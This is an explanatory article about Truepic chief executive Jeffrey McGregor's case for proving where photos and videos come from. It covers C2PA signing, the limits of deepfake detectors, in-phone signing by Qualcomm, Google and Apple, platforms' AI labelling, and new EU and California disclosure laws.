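# Jeffrey McGregor on Proving Where Photos and Videos Come From

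## Who McGregor is and why he would prove what is real

Jeffrey McGregor is the chief executive of Truepic, a company in San Diego that certifies photographs and videos. He argues that we should respond to deepfakes, realistic AI-made images and recordings of people and events, by proving which media are authentic. Detection, the more familiar approach, means examining a finished file to judge whether someone manipulated it or made it with AI. McGregor favors provenance, a record of a file's origin and editing history that begins when the camera takes the picture. Truepic helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains the open technical standard for such records.

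McGregor studied information technology at Rutgers University and started a web agency there, according to *Jeffrey McGregor*, a member profile from the International Academy of Digital Arts and Sciences (IADAS). The profile also lists him as a guest writer for The Wall Street Journal and Forbes, but includes no article titles. He then founded Dash, a phone app that diners used to split and pay their bills. According to VentureBeat, Dash worked in about 250 bars and restaurants and had raised less than $2 million when the reservation company Reserve bought it. PYMNTS's *Reserve has a new app in place* (2016) dates the announcement to 1 April 2016. McGregor and his engineers moved to Reserve, and he went from there to Truepic, where he joined the founder, Craig Stack.

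Sources differ on when Truepic was founded. Korn's *We no longer know what reality is*, a 2023 CNN report, and Tech Brew's *Anti-deepfake company Truepic authenticates images, rather than detecting fakes* both give 2015. *Trust what you see*, a 2024 post by the chip maker Qualcomm about its work with Truepic, gives 2016.

In an early interview with Kaptur, a site about imaging technology, McGregor called Truepic a "digital notary". Its app computed a fingerprint of each new photo before sending it. The company then added the verified time and place, tested for fraud, and wrote the fingerprint to a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers. McGregor credited the blockchain with making Truepic possible. The C2PA standard, which Truepic later helped write, relies on digital signatures carried with the file.

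Microsoft, Adobe and Sony invested in Truepic, directly or through their funds, and were also its partners in the C2PA standard. In September 2021 Truepic raised $26 million, which brought its total to $36 million. Microsoft's venture fund M12 led the round, and Biometric Update's *Truepic raises $26M to fight deepfakes and image fraud* lists Adobe, Sony's innovation fund, Hearst Ventures and Stone Point Capital among the other investors. Truepic had about 100 customers at the time, including insurers that wanted to trust photographs of accidents. The C2PA, founded the same year, merged two older efforts: the Content Authenticity Initiative, led by Adobe, and Project Origin, in which Microsoft and the BBC worked against disinformation in digital news. Truepic, Intel and Sony also took part in the C2PA.

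### How a signature seals one photograph

Suppose a driver photographs a dented car door at 10:14 on 3 March, using an app that signs pictures.

The app first runs the image data through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value called a hash, commonly 256 bits long. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single bit of the picture changes about half the bits of the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second picture with the same hash as the first.

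Next the app writes a record containing the hash, the time, the place and the device, and signs it. Signing uses a pair of keys, one secret and one public. Call the picture P, its hash h = H(P), and the record m, which contains h. From m and the secret key the app computes a signature s. Anyone who has the public key can check that s fits m, but producing an s that fits some other record takes the secret key. (Keeping that key away from forgers is a problem of its own, and Truepic and Qualcomm took it up inside the phone's processor.)

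Anyone can generate a key pair and call it Truepic's, so the app adds a certificate, in which a trusted authority states that the public key belongs to a given company, device or program. Microsoft notes that the C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the same kind that secure websites use. The record, signature and certificate travel with the file as its Content Credentials, which is also the name of the label that viewers see.

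When an insurance adjuster opens the file, the adjuster's software hashes the picture, compares the result with h, tests s against the public key, and traces the certificate back to an authority on its list. If every check passes, the picture has not changed since the holder of that key signed it.

Suppose someone alters one pixel of the dent. The altered picture P′ gives a different hash, H(P′) ≠ h, and the check fails. The forger could write the new hash into the record, but then the old signature would no longer match. The forger could make a mathematically valid signature with another key, but its certificate would name somebody else or lead to no authority the software trusts. A failed check shows only that the file changed, and a messaging service that compresses the picture to save space also makes the check fail. Editing programs that follow the standard avoid this by adding a new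 signed record of what they did.

The third possibility is that the record is lost, which happens when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the photo to a service that discards attached data. The picture looks the same, but viewers no longer have a record they can use to tell it from a genuine photo that was never signed, or from a fake. This happens even to careful people. An engineer quoted in Tech Policy Press described a North American newsroom whose own software removed the C2PA record, first when files came in and again before publication.

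The more genuine photos carry a record, the more a missing record suggests a fake. Suppose fakers never attach one. If 2% of genuine photos carry a record, a missing record is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, times as likely for a fake as for a genuine photo, which is almost no evidence. If 95% carry one, the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. The percentages are only illustrations, but this is why the value of signing for the general public depends so heavily on how many others sign.

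A hidden watermark can point to a stored copy of the lost record. The Decoder reported in 2026 that Microsoft's researchers modelled 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and fingerprints under attack and found that only 20 gave high-confidence authentication. Those 20 needed either a valid record that matched the content or a watermark that led to one.

Even a perfect seal doesn't guarantee that a photo's caption is true. Suppose the driver sends in the intact photo with the caption "damage from last night's hail". The record can expose a wrong date, which is valuable because old photographs with new captions are a common kind of deception. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates fabricated images from genuine ones that carry a false date. But the record cannot show whether hail or a hammer caused the damage, and the photo is authentic either way.

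### McGregor's argument

Put together from his interviews, McGregor's case runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone can now make a convincing fake cheaply.
2. Tools that inspect finished files cannot keep up.
3. Once people know this, they doubt genuine pictures too.
4. So the proof of authenticity has to date from the moment of creation.

He held many of these views before image generators worked well. In the Kaptur interview, he worried about photo editing. He counted more than two thousand apps for altering pictures and said that trust online was evaporating. In 2024 he told Qualcomm, "AI is not the problem," and added that it had accelerated the need for a solution.

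The best-known statement of the third premise comes from the CNN interview. In May 2023 an apparently AI-made picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and caused a brief market sell-off before the authorities debunked it. "When anything can be faked, everything can be fake," McGregor told Korn. The logic goes too far, since shops still take cash even though people can forge banknotes, but there is evidence that people behave as if it were true. *Deepest Fakes*, a 2026 article in the George Washington Law Review, recalls that during the 2024 campaign Donald Trump falsely claimed that photographs of Kamala Harris's crowd were fabricated. Poynter, the journalism institute, describes politicians and even police who have learned to dismiss real photos and videos in the same way, a benefit to the guilty known as the liar's dividend.

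The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises alone. It also requires that enough genuine pictures carry a record, that viewers see it, and that they trust whoever issued the certificate. The Pentagon picture had no record that could fail a check, but in 2023 almost no real photographs of explosions had one either, so the missing record couldn't show that the picture was fake. A good detector, or a phone call to the fire department, would have been more useful that morning than C2PA.

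McGregor also sells what he recommends, so any insurer or retailer who accepts his argument is a possible customer. In a January 2026 Truepic announcement, he told retailers and manufacturers that AI-driven fraud was accelerating. His competitors have the same kind of interest. Ben Colman, chief executive of the detection company Reality Defender, told Korn that the risk was "doubling every month". Both men may be right, but their financial interest is a reason to look at what other people have measured.

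### How well detection works

A large advantage of detection is that it works on files nobody signed. It needs no cooperation from the camera maker, the photographer or the website, and anyone can apply it to a single disputed picture. Truepic's *How Can We Tell What is Real Online?* (2024) acknowledges all this and gives detection a role whenever a file has lost its credentials or never had any.

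Truepic had acted on that view in 2018, when it bought Fourandsix, whose Izitru system looked for manipulation in existing photographs. Hany Farid, a leading researcher in digital forensics and co-founder of Fourandsix, joined Truepic's board of advisers to help build a product for checking pictures taken elsewhere. McGregor called the forensic technology "the perfect complement" to Truepic's camera. But according to Tech Brew, he told Axios in 2021 that detecting manipulation after capture was "not a viable path forward" because it would not scale. The two statements are consistent if he meant that detection cannot be the general answer for the whole internet, but if he meant the second one literally, he was dismissing technology his own company had bought.

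Truepic's argument about scale starts from an estimate that AI tools generated 15 billion images in 2023. A detector that is right 99% of the time would miss 150 million of them. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to someone who has to judge every image in the world, and an adjuster with forty claims to review has a different problem. Detectors also turn out to be less than 99% accurate.

Yu and colleagues collected 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for claims about public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They tested 24 systems on both sets. The ten purpose-built visual detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the genuine photographs. General-purpose AI models caught 52% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 6% of the genuine photographs. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a balanced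 accuracy of 79%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's success rates on fakes and on genuine photographs, and random guessing would score 50%. One visual detector that had averaged 95% on eight earlier test collections fell to 61% on this one.

Small edits were the hardest to detect. For 20 of the fakes the researchers also had the original photograph, and on 17 of those pairs most systems accepted both versions as real. One case, first reported by the Chinese outlet Dazhong News, was the kind of fake an insurer or a building inspector would meet. Someone had erased two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 systems told the edited picture from the original.

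The study tested no commercial detection services. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five on 100 images chosen to be difficult, 79 of them fake and 21 genuine.

| Service | Correct overall | Fakes caught | Genuine photos accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 96% | 99% | 86% |
| Reality Defender | 85% | 84% | 90% |
| TruthScan | 49% | 35% | 100% |
| Hive | 45% | 30% | 100% |
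| Sightengine | 41% | 25% | 100% |

The first column is misleading on its own, because a program that called every image fake would score 79%. The bottom three services missed most of the fakes but never flagged a genuine photo. TruthScan and Hive ranked fakes above genuine photos quite reliably, so a lower threshold for flagging an image would probably have caught many more. Neural Defend's result is hard to reconcile with the flat claim that detection cannot keep up. But the test used just 100 images, and the 86% means the service wrongly flagged three of the 21 genuine ones.

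How often a detector's alarms are right depends on how common fakes are where it is used. Yu and colleagues report that Gemini caught 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of genuine photographs. Among 10,000 pictures of which 100 are fake, it would raise about 60 correct alarms and 155 false ones, so an alarm would be right 28% of the time. If half the pictures were fake, as might happen in a pile of already suspicious claims, an alarm would be right about 97% of the time, though Gemini would still miss 40% of the fakes.

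The two studies mostly support McGregor's second premise. No detector in either study is good enough to establish on its own whether a picture is real, and the typical one does poorly on the images people share. But "not viable" is too strong, because detectors work well as a second opinion on unsigned files, and most pictures in circulation are unsigned.

### Wilde's objection

Both approaches rely on the file for the answer. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that deepfakes have become easier to make and harder to tell from genuine recordings, but proposes institutional backstops instead of digital ones. In a podcast, *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde*, Sherman, Wilde and Patja (2025) put the problem in the context of centuries of audiovisual fakery and ask what deepfakes did, or failed to do, in the 2024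 elections.

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Rini (2019) used the word "backstop" to describe how recordings support testimony. Rini argued that people report events more honestly when a recording might contradict them, so if recordings lose their authority, testimony may become less reliable too. This is the philosophical version of McGregor's third premise. If Wilde is right, the backstop has always included the courts, newsrooms and public agencies that decide which recordings to believe. These institutions can keep doing so even when they can't tell from the pixels whether a recording is real.

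Good evidence supports Wilde's view, some of it from the detection research itself. When Yu and colleagues needed to know for certain which of their images were fake, they relied on creators' disclosures, originals that reporters had tracked down, and published investigations, without using a detector. Courts have long accepted that a typed letter alone can't prove who wrote it, so they ask who produced it and who will swear to it, and they can do the same with a video.

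Institutions have weaknesses too. They can be slow, and the Pentagon picture moved the market before any official had spoken. Many people also don't believe them. *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem* (Footen, Silverman and Michael, 2026) cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which a record low of 28% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media. Institutions also need evidence, and while thousands of people can vouch for the size of a rally crowd, the only witness to the dented door is the person who wants the money.

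A signed photograph is useful to an insurer because the insurer can require the signed record, refuse a file without one, and send an inspector if in doubt. A missing record therefore has a consequence even though it proves nothing. Signing also depends on institutions because somebody has to decide who gets a certificate. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that provenance systems are only as credible as the bodies that validate them. A viewer who distrusts a newspaper has little reason to trust its signature on a photograph.

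McGregor's premise about spreading doubt therefore doesn't support everything he concludes from it about the internet at large, where nobody can require a record and many people distrust the issuers. It supports much more in the cases he described when Korn asked about demand. He said the interest was coming from "anyone that is making a decision based off of a photo".

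## Signing photographs inside the phone with Qualcomm

A missing record is a reason to doubt a picture only if most genuine photographs carry one, and most photographs come from phones. In 2020 Truepic cited an estimate that people took 85% of all pictures in 2017 with smartphones. Few people own a dedicated camera that signs its photographs. Axios' *The fight against deepfakes expands to hardware* reported that Leica's M11-P, the first camera to attach Content Credentials at the moment of capture, cost nearly $10,000 in 2023. McGregor wants ordinary phones to sign photographs in their processors. His partner is Qualcomm, whose Snapdragon chips run hundreds of millions of Android phones.

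McGregor made the case most fully in *Future of Transparency in Gen AI Starts with Smartphones*, an October 2023 article on Truepic's blog. He wrote it with Judd Heape, who manages Qualcomm's camera products. They said AI image generators were moving onto phones, so the same device would soon make both real photographs and convincing synthetic ones. They wanted the phone to sign both when it created them. Any website, phone or browser that supported the C2PA standard could then show where a file came from, and an editing program could add its changes to the record. They also predicted that authentic media, "created by light", would become more valuable as synthetic media spread.

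### Why an app is not enough

Truepic already had an app that signed photographs, and an app works on phones people already own. But the app depends on the phone's operating system. When the driver photographs the dented door, the sensor records the light, an image processor turns the readings into a picture, and the operating system passes the picture to the app, which hashes and signs it. Someone who controls the operating system might steal the app's secret key and sign anything. Or they might give the app a fake picture, and the app would produce a valid signature for it.

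A trusted execution environment is a protected part of the phone's processor where software can use a key that ordinary apps can't reach. This makes the key much harder to steal, the benefit Qualcomm stressed in its 2024 post. It doesn't prevent someone from swapping in a different picture before signing unless the pixels also have a protected route from the sensor to the place where the phone signs them.

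McGregor's other reason is that it saves phone makers work. A manufacturer that wanted signed photos would otherwise have to write the signing software, protect a key on every handset and arrange certificates. He told Qualcomm that both companies wanted to make this "turnkey and secure", an arrangement that would also make Truepic the supplier.

### From prototype to built-in library

The 2020 prototype, called Foresight, ran on a test phone with the Snapdragon 865 chip. Truepic put a signing program in the trusted execution environment, connected it to Android, ran a certificate authority in the cloud, and added a "Secure" mode to the phone's camera app. In that mode, the picture travelled through a protected hardware route, and the phone signed the pixels together with the date and time, the location and a 3D depth map. The depth map was a defense against rebroadcast, in which someone photographs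 a screen or print to pass off an old or fake image as new, because it could reveal that the subject was flat. When Android Police (2020) watched a demonstration by video call, the presenter had to film the phone because screen sharing couldn't show the protected camera preview.

Foresight was still a proof of concept. It couldn't sign video, and its record was lost if a photo was edited or converted to another file format. A phone maker would have needed to build in the software, ship the modified camera app and provide depth sensing, and the phone's owner would then have needed to choose the mode. Cipriani, writing for Time, expected phones with Foresight to reach consumers in spring 2022.

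In October 2023 Truepic and Qualcomm demonstrated image signing on the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 chip. McGregor and Heape wrote that phone makers could use it from the chip's second wave of production in mid-2024. Truepic's code ran as firmware in the chip's trusted execution environment, and apps could use it to attach Content Credentials to a photograph or an AI-made image. Android Authority's *Truepic is a name you don't know yet* (2024) describes a demonstration in which a Truepic vice president took a photo, altered it with AI, and displayed the details of both the original and the alteration.

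According to Truepic (2023), phones could sign AI-made images by default but would sign real photographs only if users, phone makers and app makers opted in. There is a reasonable case for asking first, since the record can include a time and place. But McGregor's argument depends on signing real photographs, and somebody had to turn that feature on. Alex Katouzian, a senior vice president at Qualcomm, told Axios that he expected camera apps to adopt it within a few years and trusted their makers to "do the right thing".

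Truepic (2025) announced in September that Qualcomm would include its library for signing and reading Content Credentials in photographs and videos in the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. Truepic did not say in the announcement how much of the work happens in the trusted execution environment, or whether the pixels take a protected route as they did in Foresight. Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief* lists Truepic photo capture, with a C2PA-compliant certificate authority, among the chip's security features. Manufacturers no longer have to add the library, but their camera apps still have to use it.

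### Chips that can sign and phones that do

McGregor said in the 2025 announcement that the new chip would bring "Content Credentials to billions of devices worldwide". That is too many for one chip, which Qualcomm (2025) describes as a premium product for flagship phones from brands including Samsung, Xiaomi, OnePlus and Sony. Manufacturers together ship a little over a billion phones a year, and most of those are cheaper models. The forecast could come true only if Qualcomm also put the library into its cheaper chips and kept it there for years. Even then, billions of phones would be able to sign photographs, but they might not all do so.

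Samsung's phones show how much that distinction matters. Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite SM8750 3 AB Product Brief* advertised the previous chip as a way to authenticate photos "as real and not AI-generated via Truepic with C2PA seals". Samsung used that chip in the Galaxy S25. But PetaPixel's *Samsung's Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It's AI's Fault* (2025) reported that the phone attached Content Credentials to images people had made or edited with AI, but not to ordinary photographs. Even for the AI images, people could at first see the credentials only in Samsung's Gallery app, according to Android Authority's *The Galaxy S25 is leading the pack with tracking AI-powered image edits* (2025).

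Qualcomm (2026) says the Galaxy S26 Ultra uses the 8 Elite Gen 5 worldwide, so Samsung could now use Truepic's library on a large scale. In *AI deepfakes are a train wreck and Samsung's selling tickets*, published in February, Hollister (2026) describes asking four Samsung executives whether they had new ideas for dealing with AI images. Won-Joon Choi, the mobile division's chief operating officer, replied that C2PA gives people a way to check that pictures "are made by AI", and that the industry had to solve the problem together. None of the answers Hollister reports includes a plan to sign ordinary photographs.

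The Leitzphone, which Leica developed with Xiaomi, comes closer. TechInsights' *Xiaomi Leica Leitzphone (25128PNA1G) Deep Dive Teardown* (2026) confirms that it has the 8 Elite Gen 5. Leica says a dedicated security chip adds C2PA data to original images, but doesn't name Truepic or say whether signing is on by default. The phone costs €1,999, and PetaPixel's *Leica Leitzphone Hands-on* (2026) calls it "a niche luxury product".

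A year after McGregor's forecast, there is no clear example of a Snapdragon phone that signs every ordinary photograph by default, but Qualcomm continues to extend what the chips can do. 안 (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, quotes Heape as saying in September 2026 that Snapdragon's image processor supports C2PA for photos, video and audio. Mounir Ibrahim, Truepic's head of public affairs, was more cautious than McGregor had been. In *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, Ibrahim (2026) wrote that companies were making authentication available across phones, cameras and software, but that it would take time to become ubiquitous.

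### Google's Pixel 10 and Apple's Reference Image

Google went further than the Snapdragon phone makers. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the Pixel 10 attaches Content Credentials to every photo its camera app creates. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, the Pixel 10 was also the first device to reach the higher of the two security levels in the C2PA's product certification program.

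The Pixel can also timestamp its own photos offline. Certificates expire, so anyone who checks an old photo needs proof that the phone signed it while the certificate was still valid. A phone normally gets that proof from a timestamp server, which requires a connection. Google instead keeps a trusted clock in a secure part of the phone, separate from the Android clock that the user can change. The phone sets this clock regularly while online and can then use it offline until the phone loses power.

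Google follows the C2PA standard, which Truepic helped write, but otherwise uses its own technology. The phone uses Google's Tensor G5 processor and Titan M2 security chip, and Google issues the certificates.

Apple (2026) introduced Reference Image for the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026 as an alternative to approaches based on C2PA. When the owner switches to a special mode, the main camera's sensor restarts in a restricted state. The sensor then signs the raw pixel data before the operating system receives it, so a compromised system can't swap in another picture unnoticed. Apple calls the result a secure digital negative.

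No one can view the negative until it is processed. If the owner chooses to develop it, the phone sends it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, servers designed so that even Apple can't see the data they process. As Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, the servers check that the sensor and phone belong together, do only the processing needed to produce a picture, and add Apple's signature. The owner keeps the normal photo and can edit it freely, while the reference image still shows what the sensor recorded.

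Apple proves that a photo was taken between two times. The phone collects a signed time token from Apple about every 15 minutes and requests another after each reference photo. If the driver's phone received one token at 10:05 and the next at 10:15, the driver took the picture between those times. A hiker who had no signal from nine in the morning until five in the afternoon could prove only that a photo was taken during those eight hours. A Pixel would give the minute, but the viewer would have to trust the phone's internal clock.

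Some of Apple's criticisms of its competitors don't apply to the Pixel. Apple says C2PA-based approaches can tie a photo to a particular person or device, but Google uses a separate key and certificate for each picture. Apple also faults earlier systems for taking the time from the general operating system, but the Pixel uses a separate clock. Apple's criticism of where other systems sign photos is stronger, because Google acknowledges that its own system depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system.

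Foresight had a separate secure mode six years before Apple did, but Apple's account of its design doesn't mention Truepic. The idea is older than either product. By 2014, Gregory and colleagues at the human rights organization WITNESS, together with the Guardian Project, were arguing for a "proof mode" on every camera. They spoke to Apple about it in 2016 or 2017.

Apple's design gives stronger evidence about a single disputed photo, provided the photographer expected the dispute and switched modes in time. Google's gives somewhat weaker evidence but covers every photo, so a missing record is more suspicious. In either design, a signature alone doesn't show whether the camera was pointed at a real scene. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) raised the problem of photographing a screen. Apple runs a private fraud check on the raw sensor data,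 but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the check looks for rebroadcast images, such as photos of a screen.

### Services that can't read the record

Android Authority objected in 2024 that signing a photo helps only if the service receiving it can read the signature. Instagram, for example, did not support Truepic's system at the time, so nobody could check a signed photo from a Snapdragon phone there. Nearly every major platform would have to support the system.

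Platforms don't have to join Truepic, because C2PA is an open standard. They can read and preserve the record with someone else's software or write their own. Android Authority accepted this but thought it made the task only slightly less daunting. Each platform still decides whether to keep and show the record.

### Cameras that sign fakes

A valid signature on a false picture is a more serious problem. Nikon introduced C2PA signing on its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organizations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. According to the customer notice in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, the company confirmed a technical problem on 4 September and suspended the service. The flaw let people obtain valid signatures on images that were not genuine photographs. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after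 major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon decided to withdraw every certificate it had issued, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong.

Better hardware reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that a checking site would accept forged images as genuine Pixel Camera photos if the phone's operating system had been compromised. This strengthens McGregor's case for signing photos below the app level, but it also shows why protecting the signing key is not enough. Foresight protected the pixels until they were signed. Buyers of the newer Snapdragon phones would need to know whether their camera app does the same.

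Defenders of C2PA can answer that the standard allows for failures, because an issuer can withdraw a certificate. Apple's version is more selective than Nikon's was, because it can revoke the images from one suspect sensor without exposing the photographer's identity. But withdrawal protects viewers only if their software checks for it. PetaPixel reported in *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) that some online checkers still accepted images from cameras whose certificates Nikon had withdrawn. The C2PA's software kit already included code to check for withdrawn certificates, but Nikon couldn't make other websites run it.

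## Labelling AI-generated media, from a signed deepfake to legal duties

The kind of signature used to authenticate photographs can also label media as AI-generated. In April 2023 Truepic released *Mirror of Reflection*, a video in which an AI-made likeness of the author Nina Schick speaks to the camera. Revel.ai, a studio in Amsterdam, made the video with Schick's permission, and Truepic signed it. Truepic's *First Digitally Transparent “Deepfake” Video Charts Path to More Authentic Internet* (2023) presented it as proof that creators and AI companies could label their work as computer-generated from the start.

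The production took several months, according to Truepic's *From ‘Mirror of Reflection’ to AI slop* (2025). Schick traveled to Amsterdam for hours of photography and voice recording, and the team then spent weeks training and refining a model of her. They signed and timestamped the finished video as AI-generated.

*Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with McGregor, describes what a viewer would see. Hovering over an icon in the top right corner of the player opened a panel showing that the video contained AI-generated content, that Revel.ai had produced it, and when. The information came from a C2PA record inside the video file. Truepic issued a new certificate for every photo or video it signed.

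If anyone changed the file, the signature broke and the icon disappeared, so the video looked like any other unlabelled video. The icon also appeared only in players that supported C2PA. Truepic offered embed code that added this support to other websites, but McGregor said the big platforms had not adopted the standard.

McGregor wanted every piece of content generated on the internet to be signed, and he argued that there was no technical obstacle. The tools existed, the standard was open, and a certificate cost "fractions and fractions of a penny". Cost does look like a minor obstacle, since at a tenth of a cent each, signing the 15 billion AI images that Truepic estimated for 2023 would have cost the whole industry $15 million. Platforms still had to display the signed information, and McGregor thought some might need "legislative pressure" before they did.

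### Labels that makers choose to add

Revel.ai and Schick wanted viewers to know their video was synthetic, but someone who fakes a photo to deceive people does not. Axios' *A convincing AI-made video that tells on itself* (2023) made this objection on the day the video was released, and added that people mostly want to know that real content is real. McGregor largely agreed. He said labels on synthetic media could educate the public and encourage other responsible companies, but that most content of every kind would need a label to limit the harm from deepfakes. Until then, he said, "You should not trust digital video." This advice is in tension with the worry he expressed to Hendrix that fakes would discredit real recordings.

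A label catches more people if the AI tool adds it automatically. A careless hoaxer may leave it in place, and a determined one has to remove it or find another tool. OpenAI took this approach with Sora, the video app it released in autumn 2025, which added both Content Credentials and a visible logo. But both were easy to avoid. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither, and that other services offered to erase the logo. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that Sora's download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking on the video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

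By then Truepic was less hopeful. It had made a new video, about as lifelike as the one of Schick, in ten minutes and for free. The company concluded that AI tools had spread faster than Content Credentials, and that most AI platforms had not adopted responsible labelling and "may never do so". Its main example of the spread of AI-generated media was Sora, an odd choice because Sora did sign its videos. The bigger problem with Sora's videos arose after people posted them.

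### What platforms do with the record

The Post generated a Sora video, confirmed that it had Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave any sign that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in a description that viewers had to click to open. One clip can't establish how often each platform fails, but the same result on all eight is unlikely to be chance.

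Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same autumn. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes used it only internally.

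The results were better in March 2026, when Indicator posted more than 200 new items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform not to improve.

Some of these failures came from companies using different signals. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta marked its AI images with a simple metadata field instead of a C2PA record. Instagram recognized some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest could read OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's. So a label can fail to appear even when the AI company adds it and the platform intends to show it.

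Patchy labelling also makes unlabelled pictures harder to interpret. Suppose half the striking images in a feed are AI-made, and the platform never labels a real one by mistake. If it labels 67% of the AI images, 25% of the unlabelled images are AI-made. At Instagram's rate of 14%, the figure is 46%, so a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing label. These rates also overstate how well the platforms label AI images, because Indicator used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and a hoaxer can use other tools.

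In 2026, YouTube stopped relying on creators to disclose their use of AI, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

### The watermark in the McConnell photo

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive an upload that discards the attached record. In July 2026 an image of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, connected to medical tubes, spread across Reddit and X. McConnell had been hospitalized in June, which made the picture plausible. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that Snopes fact-checkers found SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, in the image and determined that it was AI-made.

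Content Credentials would have given viewers more information, including the program that made the image, the date and any later edits recorded under the standard. But they would probably not have survived being shared on social media. SynthID can survive compression, resizing and screenshots. It revealed much less about the picture's history, but in this case people only needed to know that AI had made it.

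The watermark worked because the hoaxer had used a generator that adds one and Snopes had a tool that could find it. If Snopes had found no watermark, the picture could still have come from another generator. eWeek tried Google's and OpenAI's checking tools on a few images. Google's Gemini detected a cropped image from Google's own generator but missed one from ChatGPT. OpenAI's tool detected an original ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it, and also missed images from Gemini. The McConnell image had spread widely before anyone checked it, so the watermark only helped to settle the argument afterward.

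### How viewers respond

Labels can work when people notice them. The Post cites research by Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, who found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people it was fake.

The evidence from ordinary feeds is less encouraging. In April 2026 PolitiFact found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI-made videos of American service members during the Iran war. The fake military videos had 29.6 million views in total. Some had AI labels, but people commenting on those videos still didn't seem to realize they were AI-made. The comments show that some viewers can take a video for real even when the platform counts it as labelled, but not how many do, because commenters are a small and unrepresentative group.

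A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society cites the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's point that many people who share fakes don't care whether the content is real as long as it confirms what they already believe. Better labels would do little to change that.

### From promises to legal duties

In February 2024 Truepic joined Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies in signing the AI Elections Accord at the Munich Security Conference. The signatories promised to develop tools against deceptive AI election content, including provenance and watermarking where feasible. They also promised to assess the risks of their models, look for and respond to such content on their platforms, and explain their policies to the public. The accord was voluntary, with no penalties and no body to check whether companies kept their promises.

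Mounir Ibrahim made Truepic's case to Congress in a November 2023 statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website. He argued that media had to be signed at the moment of capture or generation, because only then could a system ensure the highest integrity in the data. He cited the Schick video as an example of what this could do for synthetic media. He had already told Hendrix that several Senate offices were considering transparency rules for high-risk content, such as media touching on national security or using a known person's likeness.

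A year later, Truepic gave the Senate Commerce Committee an upbeat account of adoption, and Ibrahim named LinkedIn, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook among the sites using Content Credentials. That may well have been true, since a platform can read a record without showing it to users. But senators could easily have concluded that users would see where a video came from, and in the Post's test a year after the testimony, they mostly could not.

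McGregor's forecast about legislative pressure has held up better. The transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must mark AI output in a machine-readable form, and Compliance Week notes that many cases also require a visible disclosure. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, every provider offering its products in the EU had until 2 December to make its output detectable in some way. The 82 companies that signed the relevant part of an EU code of practice also agreed to build a public detector. The rules apply to providers and users of AI systems, but camera makers have no matching duty to sign real photographs.

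California's AI Transparency Act, which goes further, also took effect on 2 August. The state amended it twice on 30 September, and one of the amendments, SB 1000, applied immediately.

| Who | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers | Put a hidden record in AI-made images, video and audio; offer a free tool that reads it | Now |
| Platforms with over 2 million monthly users | Look for records, show them clearly, and not knowingly remove them | 1 January 2027 |
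| Sites that offer AI models for download | Not knowingly offer models that leave out the required record | 1 January 2027 |
| Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Add a record by default on new devices | 1 January 2028 |

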